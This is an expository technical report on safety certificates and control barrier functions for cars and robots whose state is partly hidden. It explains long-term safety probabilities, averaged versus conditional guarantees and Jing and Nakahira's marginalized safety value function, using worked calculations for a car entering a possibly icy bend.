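# Safety certificates for control policies when part of the state is hidden: what a long-term safety probability means and how it is estimated

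## Safe sets, policies and variables the controller cannot see

In control engineering, a safety certificate is a function that a machine's controller evaluates each time it is about to act. The function takes the machine's current situation and the proposed action and returns a number, and the controller may take the action only if that number is zero or more. Engineers add certificates to cars, drones and walking robots whose main control software, often a learned neural network, pursues a task with no guarantee against accidents.

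A controller on a real road often cannot measure everything that matters, though much of the theory behind these tests assumes it can. A car's sensors measure its speed accurately, but they give no direct reading of the grip on the next stretch of road and cannot detect a child behind a parked bus. Hidden variables such as these, which most research papers call "latent variables", are parts of the system's state that affect what happens next but that the controller cannot observe. A certificate for such a car usually has to provide a guarantee weaker than certainty, and its numbers may have to come from driving records that omit the hidden variables.

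### States, actions and policies

The state of a system is a set of quantities sufficient to describe it and predict its behaviour (Hsu, Hu and Fisac's 2023 review, *The Safety Filter*). For a car, these might be position, speed and tyre grip. An action is whatever the controller can set directly at each step, such as the brake pressure. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state, or sometimes each state and time step, either one action or a probability for each available action. Time runs in steps from 0 to a last step H, called the horizon.

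Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for every combination of present state and action. If these chances depend only on the present state and action, the system has the Markov property. Whether it holds depends on what the description of the system includes. Suppose the description of a car includes speed and position but not grip, and ice tends to last. A skid one second ago then makes ice more likely now, so the chances also depend on the car's history and the Markov property fails.

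The central work on certificates of this kind, *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025), rules that case out. It assumes that the hidden variable takes a fresh value at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current observable state. This is a strong assumption for ice, but it gives the observable state the Markov property by itself.

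The safe set is the set of observable states that count as safe, such as all speeds within the limit. In the driving simulation that Jing and Nakahira use, the limit is 3 on some stretches of road and 5 on others. The controller can always tell whether it is obeying the limit, but it cannot observe how slippery the road is, and so cannot tell how well the brakes will work.

### Staying inside a set

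A car that is under the limit now may be over it a second later, so being in the safe set at one moment doesn't guarantee staying there. Forward invariance is a stronger condition. A set is forward invariant under a policy if the system, started anywhere in the set, stays in it from then on. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety this way. The condition is useful because it can be established by checking a single step from each state in the set. If every such step leads to another state in the set, the system never leaves.

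The set that a designer declares safe is seldom invariant, because it usually contains irrecoverable states. A state is *irrecoverable* if it is still safe but the system will become unsafe whatever the controller does, a definition that *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) states formally. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 40 metres away, with no room to steer around it, can stop in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres if the tyres allow braking at 8 metres per second squared. If ice cuts the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres and will hit the wall. So whether a given speed and distance are recoverable can depend on the road surface.

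Hsu and colleagues use "safe set" only for states from which the robot can stay safe for all time, and they call the designer's larger set the constraint set. This report follows Jing and Nakahira, who use "safe set" for the designer's whole set, including irrecoverable states.

Finding some invariant set is easy. As Hsu and colleagues remark, a robot that never moves will never bump into anything in a static room. But the standard numerical method for finding the largest invariant set becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables. Random disturbances also make the set's boundary less sharp, and some designs accept states from which a backup policy can bring the system back with high probability, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) does.

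### Filters and certificates

A safety filter sits between the task software and the machine. It monitors each planned action and changes it only when it has to. One common design, the control barrier function, works with a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set. Ames and colleagues require the action u to satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge of the set, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all. The filter then picks the action closest to the planned one that meets the condition.

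For a speed limit of 30 metres per second, h can be 30 minus the speed, and α(h) can be h itself. At 25 metres per second the car may accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared, so the filter leaves a planned acceleration of 3 unchanged. At 29 the filter reduces the same planned acceleration to 1, and at 30 it allows no acceleration.

How often a safety filter intervenes matters to the machine's user. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filter designs by the set of states in which each leaves the planned action unchanged. All three check whether a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt, would still work, so they can override a plan that would have stayed safe by other means. Jing and Nakahira's certificate similarly evaluates an action on the assumption that a fixed policy takes over afterwards.

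In their notation, the certificate is a function S(x, u, t) of the observable state x, the action u and the time t. An action is allowed when S(x, u, t) ≥ 0, and the controller takes the allowed action closest to the plan. S is built from probabilities of staying safe and uses only inputs the controller can observe.

### What goes wrong when a variable is hidden

The barrier condition above contains $\dot h$, the rate at which the safety margin changes. Computing it requires knowing how the speed will respond to the pedals, which on a slippery road depends on the grip. Jing and Nakahira's simulation gives slipperiness a value from 0 to 3 and subtracts it from the strength of the braking or acceleration command. Random disturbances aside, a braking command of 3 reduces the speed by 3 when slipperiness is 0, by 1 when it is 2, and not at all when it is 3. The same command at the same speed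 can therefore pass the invariance test on one road and fail it on another, and the controller cannot tell which road it is on.

The controller also cannot fully learn the missing dynamics from experience. If none of the records include the slipperiness, the controller cannot separate its effect from everything else, however many records it has. This is what "partially unidentifiable" means in the paper's title.

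*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) defines safety at an intersection as keeping a minimum distance from every pedestrian, including those the car cannot detect. Under this definition, the controller may not be able to determine whether the present state is safe, let alone the next one. Jing and Nakahira avoid this problem by requiring that safety depend only on the observable state. An icy road fits this requirement well, because a car that cannot measure the ice can still detect that it has left the road. A hidden pedestrian fits it if safety means avoiding a collision, which the car can detect, rather than keeping a distance it cannot measure.

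One response is to assume the worst about everything unseen. This works for a robot in a static, unmapped building. Hsu and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe if its filter rejects every action that would leave it unable to brake to a stop within space its sensors have confirmed to be free. The same caution is much more restrictive for a car among moving pedestrians. Wang and colleagues note that safety with probability one may then be infeasible, since the car might have to wait until it had information about the whole occluded area. They instead accept a small probability of failure, called the tolerance and written ε.

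Ignoring the hidden part of the state is no better. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) reports a simulated robot whose filter accounted for the physical state but not for the robot's uncertainty about its opponent. The robot stayed safe in 77.7% of runs and completed its task in 37.6%. The opponent had learned to keep the robot uncertain, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary traffic, but they show that a filter can run at every step and still fail often.

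If the sensors carry some information about the hidden quantity, a controller can estimate it and allow for the estimation error. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) does this by enlarging each obstacle by a bound on that error, and proves that the true state then avoids the real obstacle over the whole horizon with at least a chosen probability. In Jing and Nakahira's model, however, the hidden variable takes a new value at every step, so a controller cannot use past observations to learn more about its present value than the current observable state already provides.

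### From invariant sets to invariant probabilities

In the 1940s, Nagumo gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a system without a controller to stay in a set, a property called invariance. According to Ames and colleagues, researchers working on barrier certificates in the 2000s seem to have rediscovered his result while looking for ways to verify safety, and control barrier functions later extended the condition from the edge of the set to its interior and to systems with a controller. If noise can be arbitrarily large, every step carries some chance of leaving the set, and the risk accumulates. For example, a 1% risk at each of 100 independent steps leaves only about a 37% chance of no violation. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, therefore applied invariance to the probability of staying safe over a long period.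 Their controller looks only one instant ahead, but it keeps this long-term probability at 1 − ε or higher. A longer treatment, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, named the idea "probabilistic invariance". Both versions assume that the controller has accurate information about the state. Jing and Nakahira dropped that assumption in 2025 by conditioning the probability on the observable state alone and estimating it with methods designed for data with hidden causes. Later that year, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, addressed the case where the road's friction is unknown and the controller estimates it while driving.

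### A car entering a bend

A small example, constructed for this text and taken from none of the works above, makes the later calculations possible by hand. A car enters a bend on a road that may be icy. Its observable state is *fast*, *slow* or *off the road*. The safe set contains fast and slow. A slow car stays slow and safe. At each step the grip is icy with probability 0.2 and dry with probability 0.8, whatever happened before, and the controller cannot observe it. A fast car can brake hard or ease off the accelerator, with these chances for the next state:

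| Action from *fast* | Grip | Slow | Fast | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | Dry (0.8) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake hard | Icy (0.2) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **Brake hard** | **Average** | **0.90** | **0** | **0.10** |
| Ease off | Dry (0.8) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Ease off | Icy (0.2) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| **Ease off** | **Average** | **0.54** | **0.44** | **0.02** |

If the controller could observe the grip, it would brake hard on a dry road, where doing so is certain to slow the car. On ice, neither braking hard nor easing off is certain to keep the car on the road, though easing off is much safer. So a fast car on a dry road belongs to a set that the right policy can make invariant, and a fast car on ice does not. A controller required to guarantee safety would have to reject both actions, because it observes only "fast" in either case.

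It can still work with the averages. Each weights the dry and icy rows by how likely they are:

$$P(x' \mid x,u) = \sum_w P(w \mid x)\,P(x' \mid x,u,w),$$

where x′ is the next observable state and w the grip. For hard braking, the chance of ending up slow is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. These averages are the deployment statistics: they describe how observable states follow actions chosen by a controller that cannot observe the hidden variable. (Logs of human drivers who could see the ice may give different numbers.)

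Different rows can give the same averages. The averages would also be 0.90 and 0.10 if there were ice on one step in ten and a hard-braking car left the road every time it was on ice. A controller that never observes the grip doesn't need to distinguish the two cases, because the same action has the same chances in both.

Over a single step, easing off is safer than braking, with a 0.02 chance of leaving the road compared with 0.10. But after easing off, the car is still going fast with probability 0.44, in which case it is at risk again at the next step.

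## What "safe with probability 1 − ε" asserts when a variable is hidden

A fair comparison of braking hard and easing off in the bend has to cover the steps that follow the first. For this Jing and Nakahira use the long-term safety probability, the probability that the system stays in the safe set at every step up to the horizon:

$$\Psi^{\pi}(x,t) = P^{\pi}\big(X_t \in C,\; X_{t+1} \in C,\; \dots,\; X_H \in C \;\big|\; X_t = x\big).$$

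Here C is the safe set, H is the last step, x is the observable state at time t, and π is the policy that chooses actions from time t on. The states follow the deployment statistics, so the formula averages over the hidden variable.

Other researchers can also describe a result as safety with probability 1 − ε while defining it differently. They may consider a different time period, assume a different policy or start from different information, and some don't average over the hidden variable at all.

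### The stretch of time

We can conclude little about a 100-step trip from a 0.99 probability of being safe at each step. The earlier figure of a 37% chance of no violation is based on independent steps. If the same 1% of trips are unsafe at every step, 99% of trips have no violation. The probability of being safe at each step is also 0.99 if every trip has exactly one violation, equally likely to fall at any step.

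*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of guarantee for robots that estimate their own position from noisy sensors. The paper's filter keeps the robot safe with probability at least 1 − δ over each interval between two measurements, which gives at least (1 − δ)^M over M intervals. One of the simulated robots takes five measurements a second, or 300 a minute, so guaranteeing its safety for a minute with probability 0.95 would require a δ of about 0.00017. The filter calculates risk from a sample of states the robot might be in, and a δ that small requires nearly 6,000 sampled states.

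A cruder bound adds up the risks. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) studies a controller that plans a short way ahead, takes one step and plans again. If each plan is safe with probability at least 0.90, ten plans could each fail in a different tenth of cases, so the bound for all ten is 1 − 10 × 0.10 = 0. The bound is above zero for at most nine plans. In the paper's simulation, the controller makes a new plan for every 0.05 seconds of motion, so nine plans cover less than half a second.

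### The policy

A long-term safety probability also depends on the policy assumed for later steps. Suppose a fast car with two steps left eases off now. If it brakes hard at the next step when it is still fast, it stays on the road with probability 0.54 + 0.44 × 0.90 = 0.936. If it eases off again instead, the probability is 0.54 + 0.44 × 0.98 = 0.971. With a tolerance of 0.05, easing off now is acceptable only in the second case.

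In their 2024 work on probabilistic invariance, Wang and colleagues name two versions of the safety probability. "Long-term safety" is the probability of staying safe if the current controller stays in use. "Long-term avoidance" is the highest probability of staying safe that any available policy could achieve. Long-term avoidance is never lower than long-term safety, but it describes the actual trip only if the controller then follows the best policy. Jing and Nakahira use a fixed reference policy, which is often the policy that pursues the task. In their work on unknown road friction, Wang and colleagues note that the theory doesn't require the two policies to be the same.

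### What the controller knows

If you know only that the car is fast, hard braking over one step is safe with probability 0.90. If you also know that the road is icy, the probability is 0.50, and if you know that it is dry, 1.00. All three probabilities are correct because each is conditional on different information about the road.

Past observations can give partial information about the hidden variable. They add nothing to the current observable state if, as Jing and Nakahira assume, the hidden variable takes a fresh value at each step. If the variable persists from step to step, a controller can maintain a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden variable given everything observed so far, and average the safety probability over it. Wang and colleagues do this for road friction.

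The accuracy of such a safety probability depends on the accuracy of the belief about the hidden variable. In one test, the user told the system that the road was dry when it was icy, with a true friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.4. In the first round of runs, the language models that set up the controller gave it an average initial estimate of 0.82 to 0.90. Any safety probability calculated from that estimate applied to a road with more than twice the real grip. Measurements then brought the estimate down to about 0.35, and between 94% and 100% of the runs stayed safe, depending on the language model.

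### Average, every value or worst case

The remaining choice is how the hidden variable w enters the requirement. An averaged guarantee weights each value by how likely it is:

$$\sum_w P(w \mid x)\,P(\text{safe} \mid x,u,w) \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon.$$

A conditional guarantee requires P(safe | x, u, w) ≥ 1 − ε separately for every value of w. A worst-case guarantee goes further and allows no violation at all, whatever the hidden variable and the random disturbances turn out to be. For one step in the bend, with a tolerance of 0.1, the three requirements give three different answers:

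| Requirement | Brake hard | Ease off |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged: at least 0.90 overall | 0.90: allowed | 0.98: allowed |
| Conditional: at least 0.90 on each surface | 1.00 dry, 0.50 icy: rejected | 1.00 dry, 0.90 icy: allowed |
| Worst case: no chance of leaving the road | Rejected | Rejected |

So a car that brakes hard meets the averaged requirement even though every icy bend is a coin toss.

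The main argument for averaging is that a controller can't adjust to a variable it doesn't observe. It has to act the same way on dry and icy roads, and its accident rate over many separate bends will be the average across those conditions. Driving records that omit grip also favor averaging, because nobody could use them to distinguish common ice from rarer but more dangerous ice, or to check a guarantee that is conditional on grip.

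This argument is weaker than it seems, because a controller that can't see the ice can still choose an action that is tolerable on ice, such as easing off in the bend. Not seeing the grip limits which policies are available, but it doesn't settle whether to judge them by their average result or by their result on the worst surface. If we can't tell from the records how dangerous braking is on ice, that may be a reason for more caution.

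A better argument for averaging is that a conditional requirement can cause more accidents. Suppose manoeuvre A is always safe on a dry road and safe with probability 0.85 on ice, while manoeuvre B is safe with probability 0.95 on a dry road and 0.92 on ice. A conditional tolerance of 0.1 allows only B. If the road is icy one time in five, B leads to an accident in 5.6% of bends and A in 3%.

The requirement also gets harder to meet as the horizon grows, because it has to hold for every sequence of grip values. If the road is icy at two steps in a row, easing off both times is safe with probability only 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.84. Under the model, two icy steps in a row occur 4% of the time. A designer who requires 0.90 even then is choosing the car's behavior in all conditions to suit a rare case.

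A worst-case requirement restricts the car even more, and at an occluded intersection it may stop the car from moving at all. In one crossing simulated by Wang and colleagues, a car following a milder rule, which made it brake whenever it estimated any risk, took 55 seconds, while a car that accepted a 10% risk took 27.

The averaged probability for a single car doesn't show how many cars may fail together when they share the same conditions. Suppose 1,000 fast cars brake hard in the bend. If the grip varies independently from car to car, the number that leave the road will usually be close to 100. If they all drive on the same evening in the same weather, then four times in five no car leaves the road, and one time in five about 500 do. The expected number is 100 and each car meets its tolerance of 0.1 in both cases, but the difference between them is large for an ambulance service or an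 insurer. Jing and Nakahira's assumption about fresh values doesn't address this, because it concerns successive steps of a single car and not whether two cars meet the same ice.

The average also depends on the weights. If ice becomes twice as common in January, the average for hard braking drops from 0.90 to 0.80, although its safety on each surface is unchanged. One remedy is to add variables that predict ice, such as temperature or location, to the observable state. Jing and Nakahira's model allows for this, since the probabilities of the hidden values may depend on the observable state. In their simulation, slipperiness is 0 or 1 on some stretches of road and 1, 2 or 3 on others, and the controller knows the car's position. Each such variable splits one broad average into several narrower ones, so safer driving on dry stretches no longer raises the average for icy ones. Each narrower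 average still covers both icy and dry conditions where no measurable variable predicts the ice.

When the road's grip lasts long enough to measure, a designer can require the safety probability to hold for each road condition, rather than only on average over all weathers. Wang and colleagues tested their friction-estimating controller on icy roads alone, which is closer to a check of this conditional requirement. The safety probability stayed above the required 0.9 over 30 simulated runs. That is a small number of runs, but they test performance on ice, which an average would hide.

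If the hidden variable is unpredictable and unrecorded, the averaged guarantee is the one a designer can hope to establish from data. It is a reasonable basis for decisions when there are many separate encounters. For a fleet on one icy night it is not enough, and the designer also needs at least a rough estimate of how the chosen action performs on ice.

### Jing and Nakahira's objective

The requirement that Jing and Nakahira set themselves is easy to misread. It involves two policies: the reference policy π, and the filtered policy π̂, which results when the certificate overrides the actions it rejects. They require

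$$P^{\hat\pi,\pi}\big(X_t \in C,\; \dots,\; X_H \in C \;\big|\; X_0\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } t = 0, 1, \dots, H,$$

where the filtered policy acts at steps 0 to t − 1 and the reference policy acts from step t onwards. This is a set of H + 1 inequalities, one for each moment at which the filter might hand over control. Each counts safety only from the handover onwards.

For t between 0 and H, the filtered policy drives until t, and the reference policy must then be able to keep the car safe until H with probability at least 1 − ε. At t = 0 the reference policy drives the whole trip, so the inequality doesn't involve the filter. At t = H the filtered policy drives the whole trip, but the inequality covers only the final state.

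The objective limits how often the filtered policy can bring the car into irrecoverable states, such as being too close to a wall to stop on ice. A step-by-step safety check would miss this problem. If at some moment the car were in such a state in more than a fraction ε of trips, with enough steps left for it to hit the wall, the inequality for that moment would fail.

The reference policy determines how demanding the handover is. In the paper's simulation, this policy picks one of five pedal commands, from hard braking to mild acceleration, with equal probability. With a tolerance of 0.2, the objective means that if this policy took over at any one step of the ten-step trip, the car would obey the speed limit from then on with probability at least 0.8.

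The inequalities also imply that the filtered car is in the safe set at each step with probability at least 1 − ε. By themselves, they don't determine how likely it is to stay safe for the whole trip. Suppose there are ten steps after the start and ε is 0.1. Every filtered trip breaks the speed limit exactly once, equally often at each of these steps, and the reference policy never lets a car that is within the limit exceed it. At whichever step the handover comes, at most a tenth of the cars are speeding and the rest will stay safe to the end, so every inequality holds even though every filtered trip includes a violation.

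The certificate can give a stronger guarantee than its stated objective. If its numbers are exact and the filter applies it at every step, the whole trip under the filtered policy is also safe with probability at least 1 − ε, because the calculation treats a trip as failed from its first violation onwards, even if the car later slows down again. The simulation results don't show this directly, because Jing and Nakahira plot the probability of being safe at each step and the handover probability in the formula above, but not the share of filtered trips with no violation.

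The words "given X₀" impose a further limit. The probability is assessed at departure, so it averages over all the states the car might have reached by time t. A value of 0.9 at step 5 could mean that the car is certain to stay safe on 80% of trips and has a 50% chance of staying safe on the other 20%. The objective still holds even though a passenger on one of those riskier trips faces a 50% risk from then on.

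The 2024 framework by Wang and colleagues averages over states in the same way, but a designer may assume that either the original controller or the filtered one acts after time t. Assuming the filtered one would directly answer the question about the car's own trip, but the safety probability would then depend on the filter's decisions, which themselves depend on that probability. A fixed reference policy avoids this circularity, and a designer can calculate its safety probability before the car sets off.

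### Rolling windows and tail risk

Jing and Nakahira's objective covers safety only up to step H, so a car at full speed one metre from a wall at step H has met it. In their work on occluded intersections, Wang and colleagues use a rolling window instead. For every time k, they require the system to stay safe from k to k + T with probability at least 1 − ε, and in their experiment T is 10 seconds. Because the window moves forward with time, the requirement has no final step.

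However, a rolling window doesn't limit the total risk of a journey. Ten minutes of driving contains 60 separate ten-second windows. If each is safe with probability 0.95 and they are independent, the chance that all 60 are safe is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05. Setting ε = 0.05 for each window is therefore much less strict than setting it for the whole journey.

The two objectives are otherwise alike. Wang and colleagues' theorem averages over the full state of the intersection, including pedestrians the car can't see. They also estimate the safety probability under a stand-in policy, in which the car cruises at constant speed until it sees a pedestrian and then brakes.

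Both objectives count all violations equally, so a car 1 kilometre per hour over the limit counts the same as one 60 over. Tail-risk measures depend on the size of the violation. One such measure, the conditional value-at-risk of a loss at level β, is the average loss over the worst 1 − β share of outcomes, so at level 0.9 it is the average over the worst tenth.

Enwerem and colleagues define the loss as how far the system oversteps its safety limit at the worst moment of a plan, with a negative value if it stays inside the limit. They require the conditional value-at-risk of this loss to be at most zero. At level 0.9, the conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over the worst tenth of outcomes. If that average is at most zero, the smallest loss in that tenth is also at most zero, and so are the losses in all milder outcomes. The plan is therefore safe with probability at least 0.9.

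Suppose a car that stays on the road in the bend keeps 1 metre from the road's edge. When cars ease off for one step, the worst tenth of outcomes is made up of the 2% that leave the road and another 8% that don't. If the cars that leave end up 3 metres beyond the edge, the average loss is (2 × 3 − 8 × 1)/10 = −0.2 metres, and easing off is allowed. If they end up 10 metres beyond it, the average loss is 1.2 metres and easing off is rejected, although the chance of leaving the road is still 2%. Hard braking is rejected in both cases, because every outcome in its worst tenth is off the road.

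This is stricter than a bare probability, but it doesn't give a separate guarantee for icy roads, because the average still weights dry and icy outcomes by how likely each is. If ice occurred on only one step in fifty, hard braking would put 1% of cars off the road. With the 3-metre figure, the average loss would be (1 × 3 − 9 × 1)/10 = −0.6 metres, so hard braking would pass the test even though it would still put half the cars on ice off the road.

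Enwerem and colleagues tried their method on a simulated robot arm that pushes a box into a slot whose exact position is hidden. The arm's initial estimate of that position has a standard deviation of 12 millimetres, while the box has less than 9 millimetres of clearance on each side. When they raised β from 0.5 to 0.95, the success rate rose from 55% to 82%. The box struck the slot or its contents in 27% of trials at the lower setting and in none at the higher. But they ran only 11 trials at each setting, and zero collisions in 11 trials is compatible with a true collision rate above 20%. They also raised the level in the controller's cost function, so the improvement may not come from the safety constraint alone.

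## Writing the safety probability as a value function

The long-term safety probability depends on whole paths, and a system with three possible next states at each step has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths over ten steps. Reinforcement learning methods estimate a policy's expected total reward without listing every path, often from samples alone. A value function gives this expected total for each starting state. To use these methods, Jing and Nakahira rewrite the safety probability as an expected total of rewards.

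The idea of treating safety as a value function comes from work on systems with known transition probabilities. In 2008, Abate, Prandini and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, wrote the probability of staying safe as the expected value of a product:

$$\Psi^{\pi}(x,t) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\prod_{s=t}^{H} \mathbf{1}\{X_s \in C\} \;\Big|\; X_t = x\Big].$$

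The indicator **1**{·} is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so one unsafe state makes the whole product 0. They showed how to compute this quantity by working backwards from the last step. But standard reinforcement learning methods need a sum of rewards.

Hoshino and Nakahira (2024) explain in *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation* why the logarithm of the safety probability can't be treated as a sum of rewards. It is a sum with one term per step, but each term is conditional on the system having been safe at all earlier steps, and a reward may depend only on the present state. For example, if a car in the bend eases off twice and is still on the road after the first step, it survives the second with probability 0.9712/0.98, or 0.991. This is a weighted average of 1 for cars that are now slow and 0.98 for those that are still fast, so it isn't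 a property of either state. Including the full history in the state would solve the problem, but the state would then grow at every step. Hoshino and Nakahira instead add a single number to the state, and Jing and Nakahira adapt this method to systems with a hidden variable.

### Averaging out the hidden variable

The construction needs transition probabilities between observable states alone. Jing and Nakahira obtain them from their assumption that the hidden variable takes a fresh value at each step. In symbols,

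$$P(w_t \mid x_t,\ \text{past}) = P(w_t \mid x_t),$$

where "past" covers all earlier observable states, actions and hidden values.

To see what the assumption achieves, take a path from x₀ to x₁ to x₂ under actions u₀ and u₁. Its probability is a sum over both hidden values:

$$\sum_{w_0}\sum_{w_1} P(w_0 \mid x_0)\,P(x_1 \mid x_0,u_0,w_0)\,P(w_1 \mid x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1,u_1,w_1) = P(x_1 \mid x_0,u_0)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1,u_1).$$

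No factor contains both w₀ and w₁, so the double sum splits into a product of two averages, one for each step. For the bend, these are the rows marked "Average" in the table of transition chances. Statisticians call this averaging *marginalizing*, which is why Jing and Nakahira call their value function "marginalized". If ice tended to last from one step to the next, P(w₁ | x₁) would also depend on w₀ and the sum would not split.

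The formula also assumes that the controller chooses its actions without seeing the hidden variable. If a driver brakes because the road looks icy, the braking is evidence of ice, so P(w | x) is no longer the right weight.

### Freezing the process

The last state of a trip doesn't show whether the whole trip was safe, because a car that broke the speed limit at step 2 may be back under it by step 5. Jing and Nakahira therefore define a copy of the system that moves according to the deployment statistics while it is in the safe set and stops for good once it is outside:

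$$\tilde P(x' \mid x,u) = \begin{cases} P(x' \mid x,u) & \text{if } x \in C,\\ \mathbf{1}\{x' = x\} & \text{if } x \notin C.\end{cases}$$

With a speed limit of 3, one trip might look like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the real car | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Speed in the frozen process | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The real car ends within the limit, but the frozen process ends at 4, the speed at which the car first broke the limit. We can therefore tell from the frozen process's last state alone that a violation occurred.

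The whole observable state has to freeze, including the position, because the speed limit in Jing and Nakahira's simulation varies along the road. If only the speed froze at 4 while the position kept changing, the car would soon reach a stretch where 4 is legal, and the record of the violation would disappear.

The frozen process exists only in the calculation, so no real car has to stop. A designer can produce the process from a recorded trip by overwriting every state after the first unsafe one.

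### One reward at the end

The number that Jing and Nakahira add to the state is k, the number of steps left, which falls by one at each step. The reward is then

$$r(x,k) = \mathbf{1}\{k = 0\}\,\mathbf{1}\{x \in C\}.$$

The reward is 1 if no steps are left and the frozen state is safe, and 0 otherwise. The state has to include k, the number of steps left, for the reward to depend on the state alone, because k shows whether the trip has ended.

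The safety probability and the safest action also depend on k. *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Amin, Abate and colleagues, 2006) computes the safest way to run a heater that must keep a room within a temperature range for 600 minutes. If the heater is off one minute before the end, the safest policy switches it on only when the room is close to the lower limit. Early in the period, the policy switches the heater on even when the temperature is well inside the range.

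The safety value function is the expected total reward when the frozen process starts in state x with k steps left and the reference policy π chooses every action:

$$V^{\pi}(x,k) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=0}^{k} r(\hat X_\tau, K_\tau) \;\Big|\; \hat X_0 = x,\ K_0 = k,\ \pi\Big],$$

where X̂ is the frozen state and K the number of steps left. Proposition 3.1 of Jing and Nakahira's paper is the equation

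$$V^{\pi}(x,k) = \Psi^{\pi}(x,H-k).$$

With k steps left the time is H − k, so the right-hand side is the long-term safety probability from that moment on. The proof has three steps:

1. Every reward before the last is zero. The last is 1 if the frozen process is then in the safe set and 0 if it isn't. So the expected total is the probability that the frozen process ends in the safe set.
2. The frozen process ends in the safe set exactly when it has never left. If it had left at any step, it would still be at the unsafe state where it stopped.
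3. The frozen process and the real system have the same probability of never leaving. Take any path that is safe throughout. Each of its moves starts in the safe set, where the two have the same transition probabilities and follow the same policy, so both take this path with equal probability. Adding up all such paths gives the same total for both.

The two processes assign different probabilities to paths that leave the safe set and continue, but those paths contribute nothing to either side of the equation.

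The equality also depends on counting the final reward in full. Reinforcement learning programs commonly discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay. With that factor, a ten-step trip that is certain to be safe would have a value of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, which a designer could misread as a 10% risk. Jing and Nakahira use no discount, and they don't need one because there is only a single reward at a fixed time.

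### The recursions for V and Q

The safety Q-function, Q^π(x, k, u), is the same expected reward when the first action is fixed at u and the reference policy acts afterwards. The two functions determine each other through a pair of recursions, known as Bellman equations, which start from V^π(x, 0) = **1**{x ∈ C}. For k ≥ 1,

$$Q^{\pi}(x,k,u) = \sum_{x'} \tilde P(x' \mid x,u)\,V^{\pi}(x',k-1),$$

$$V^{\pi}(x,k) = \sum_{u} \pi(u \mid x,k)\,Q^{\pi}(x,k,u).$$

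The first equation averages over the possible outcomes of the action, and the second over the actions the reference policy might choose. Neither contains a reward term, because no reward is given before k reaches 0.

Abate and colleagues compute the same V with a recursion that does not freeze the process. They multiply by the indicator **1**{x ∈ C} at every step, which directly gives an unsafe state the value 0. In the frozen process, an unsafe state gets 0 because the system can never return from it. Freezing therefore adds nothing when the transition probabilities are known, but it helps when they are unknown because it puts V in a form that existing reinforcement learning methods can estimate from data.

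The simple reward gives those methods little information to learn from, since each trip yields only a 0 or a 1, at its end. In *Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning*, Hoshino, Li and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on a simulated cornering task. The estimates took about 20,000 episodes to settle, and the probabilities still differed from one trained network to another.

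In the bend, three states and two actions are few enough to calculate by hand. Let the reference policy brake hard or ease off with probability one half each. A slow car stays safe, so V(slow, k) = 1 for every k, and V(off the road, k) = 0. A fast car with no steps left is on the road, so V(fast, 0) = 1. With one step left,

- Q(fast, 1, brake) = 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90
- Q(fast, 1, ease) = 0.54 × 1 + 0.44 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98
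- V(fast, 1) = ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.98 = 0.94

With two steps left, a car that eases off and is still fast has a future worth 0.94 instead of 1, so Q(fast, 2, ease) = 0.54 + 0.44 × 0.94 = 0.9536. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Steps left | Q, brake hard | Q, ease off | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.9536 | 0.9268 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.9478 | 0.9239 |

Braking keeps the value 0.90 at every horizon because its outcome is decided after one step, when the car is either slow or off the road. Easing off loses value as the horizon grows, but it remains the safer action. V levels off at about 0.923 because nearly every car has by then slowed down or left the road. If slow cars also faced a fixed risk at each step, V would fall towards zero.

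### The reference policy and the safest policy

These numbers assume that the car's later actions are chosen at random, with equal probability. Replacing the average over actions in the second recursion with a maximum gives the maximal safety probability, which an earlier section introduced as long-term avoidance. In the bend, the safest policy is to always ease off. With two steps left, this gives a safety probability of 0.9712, compared with 0.9268 under the reference policy.

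The choice affects which starting states count as acceptable. Abate and colleagues define a probabilistic safe set as the starting states from which the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − ε, and note that the set for any given policy lies inside the set for the best policy. With ε = 0.05 and two steps left, "fast" belongs only to the larger set.

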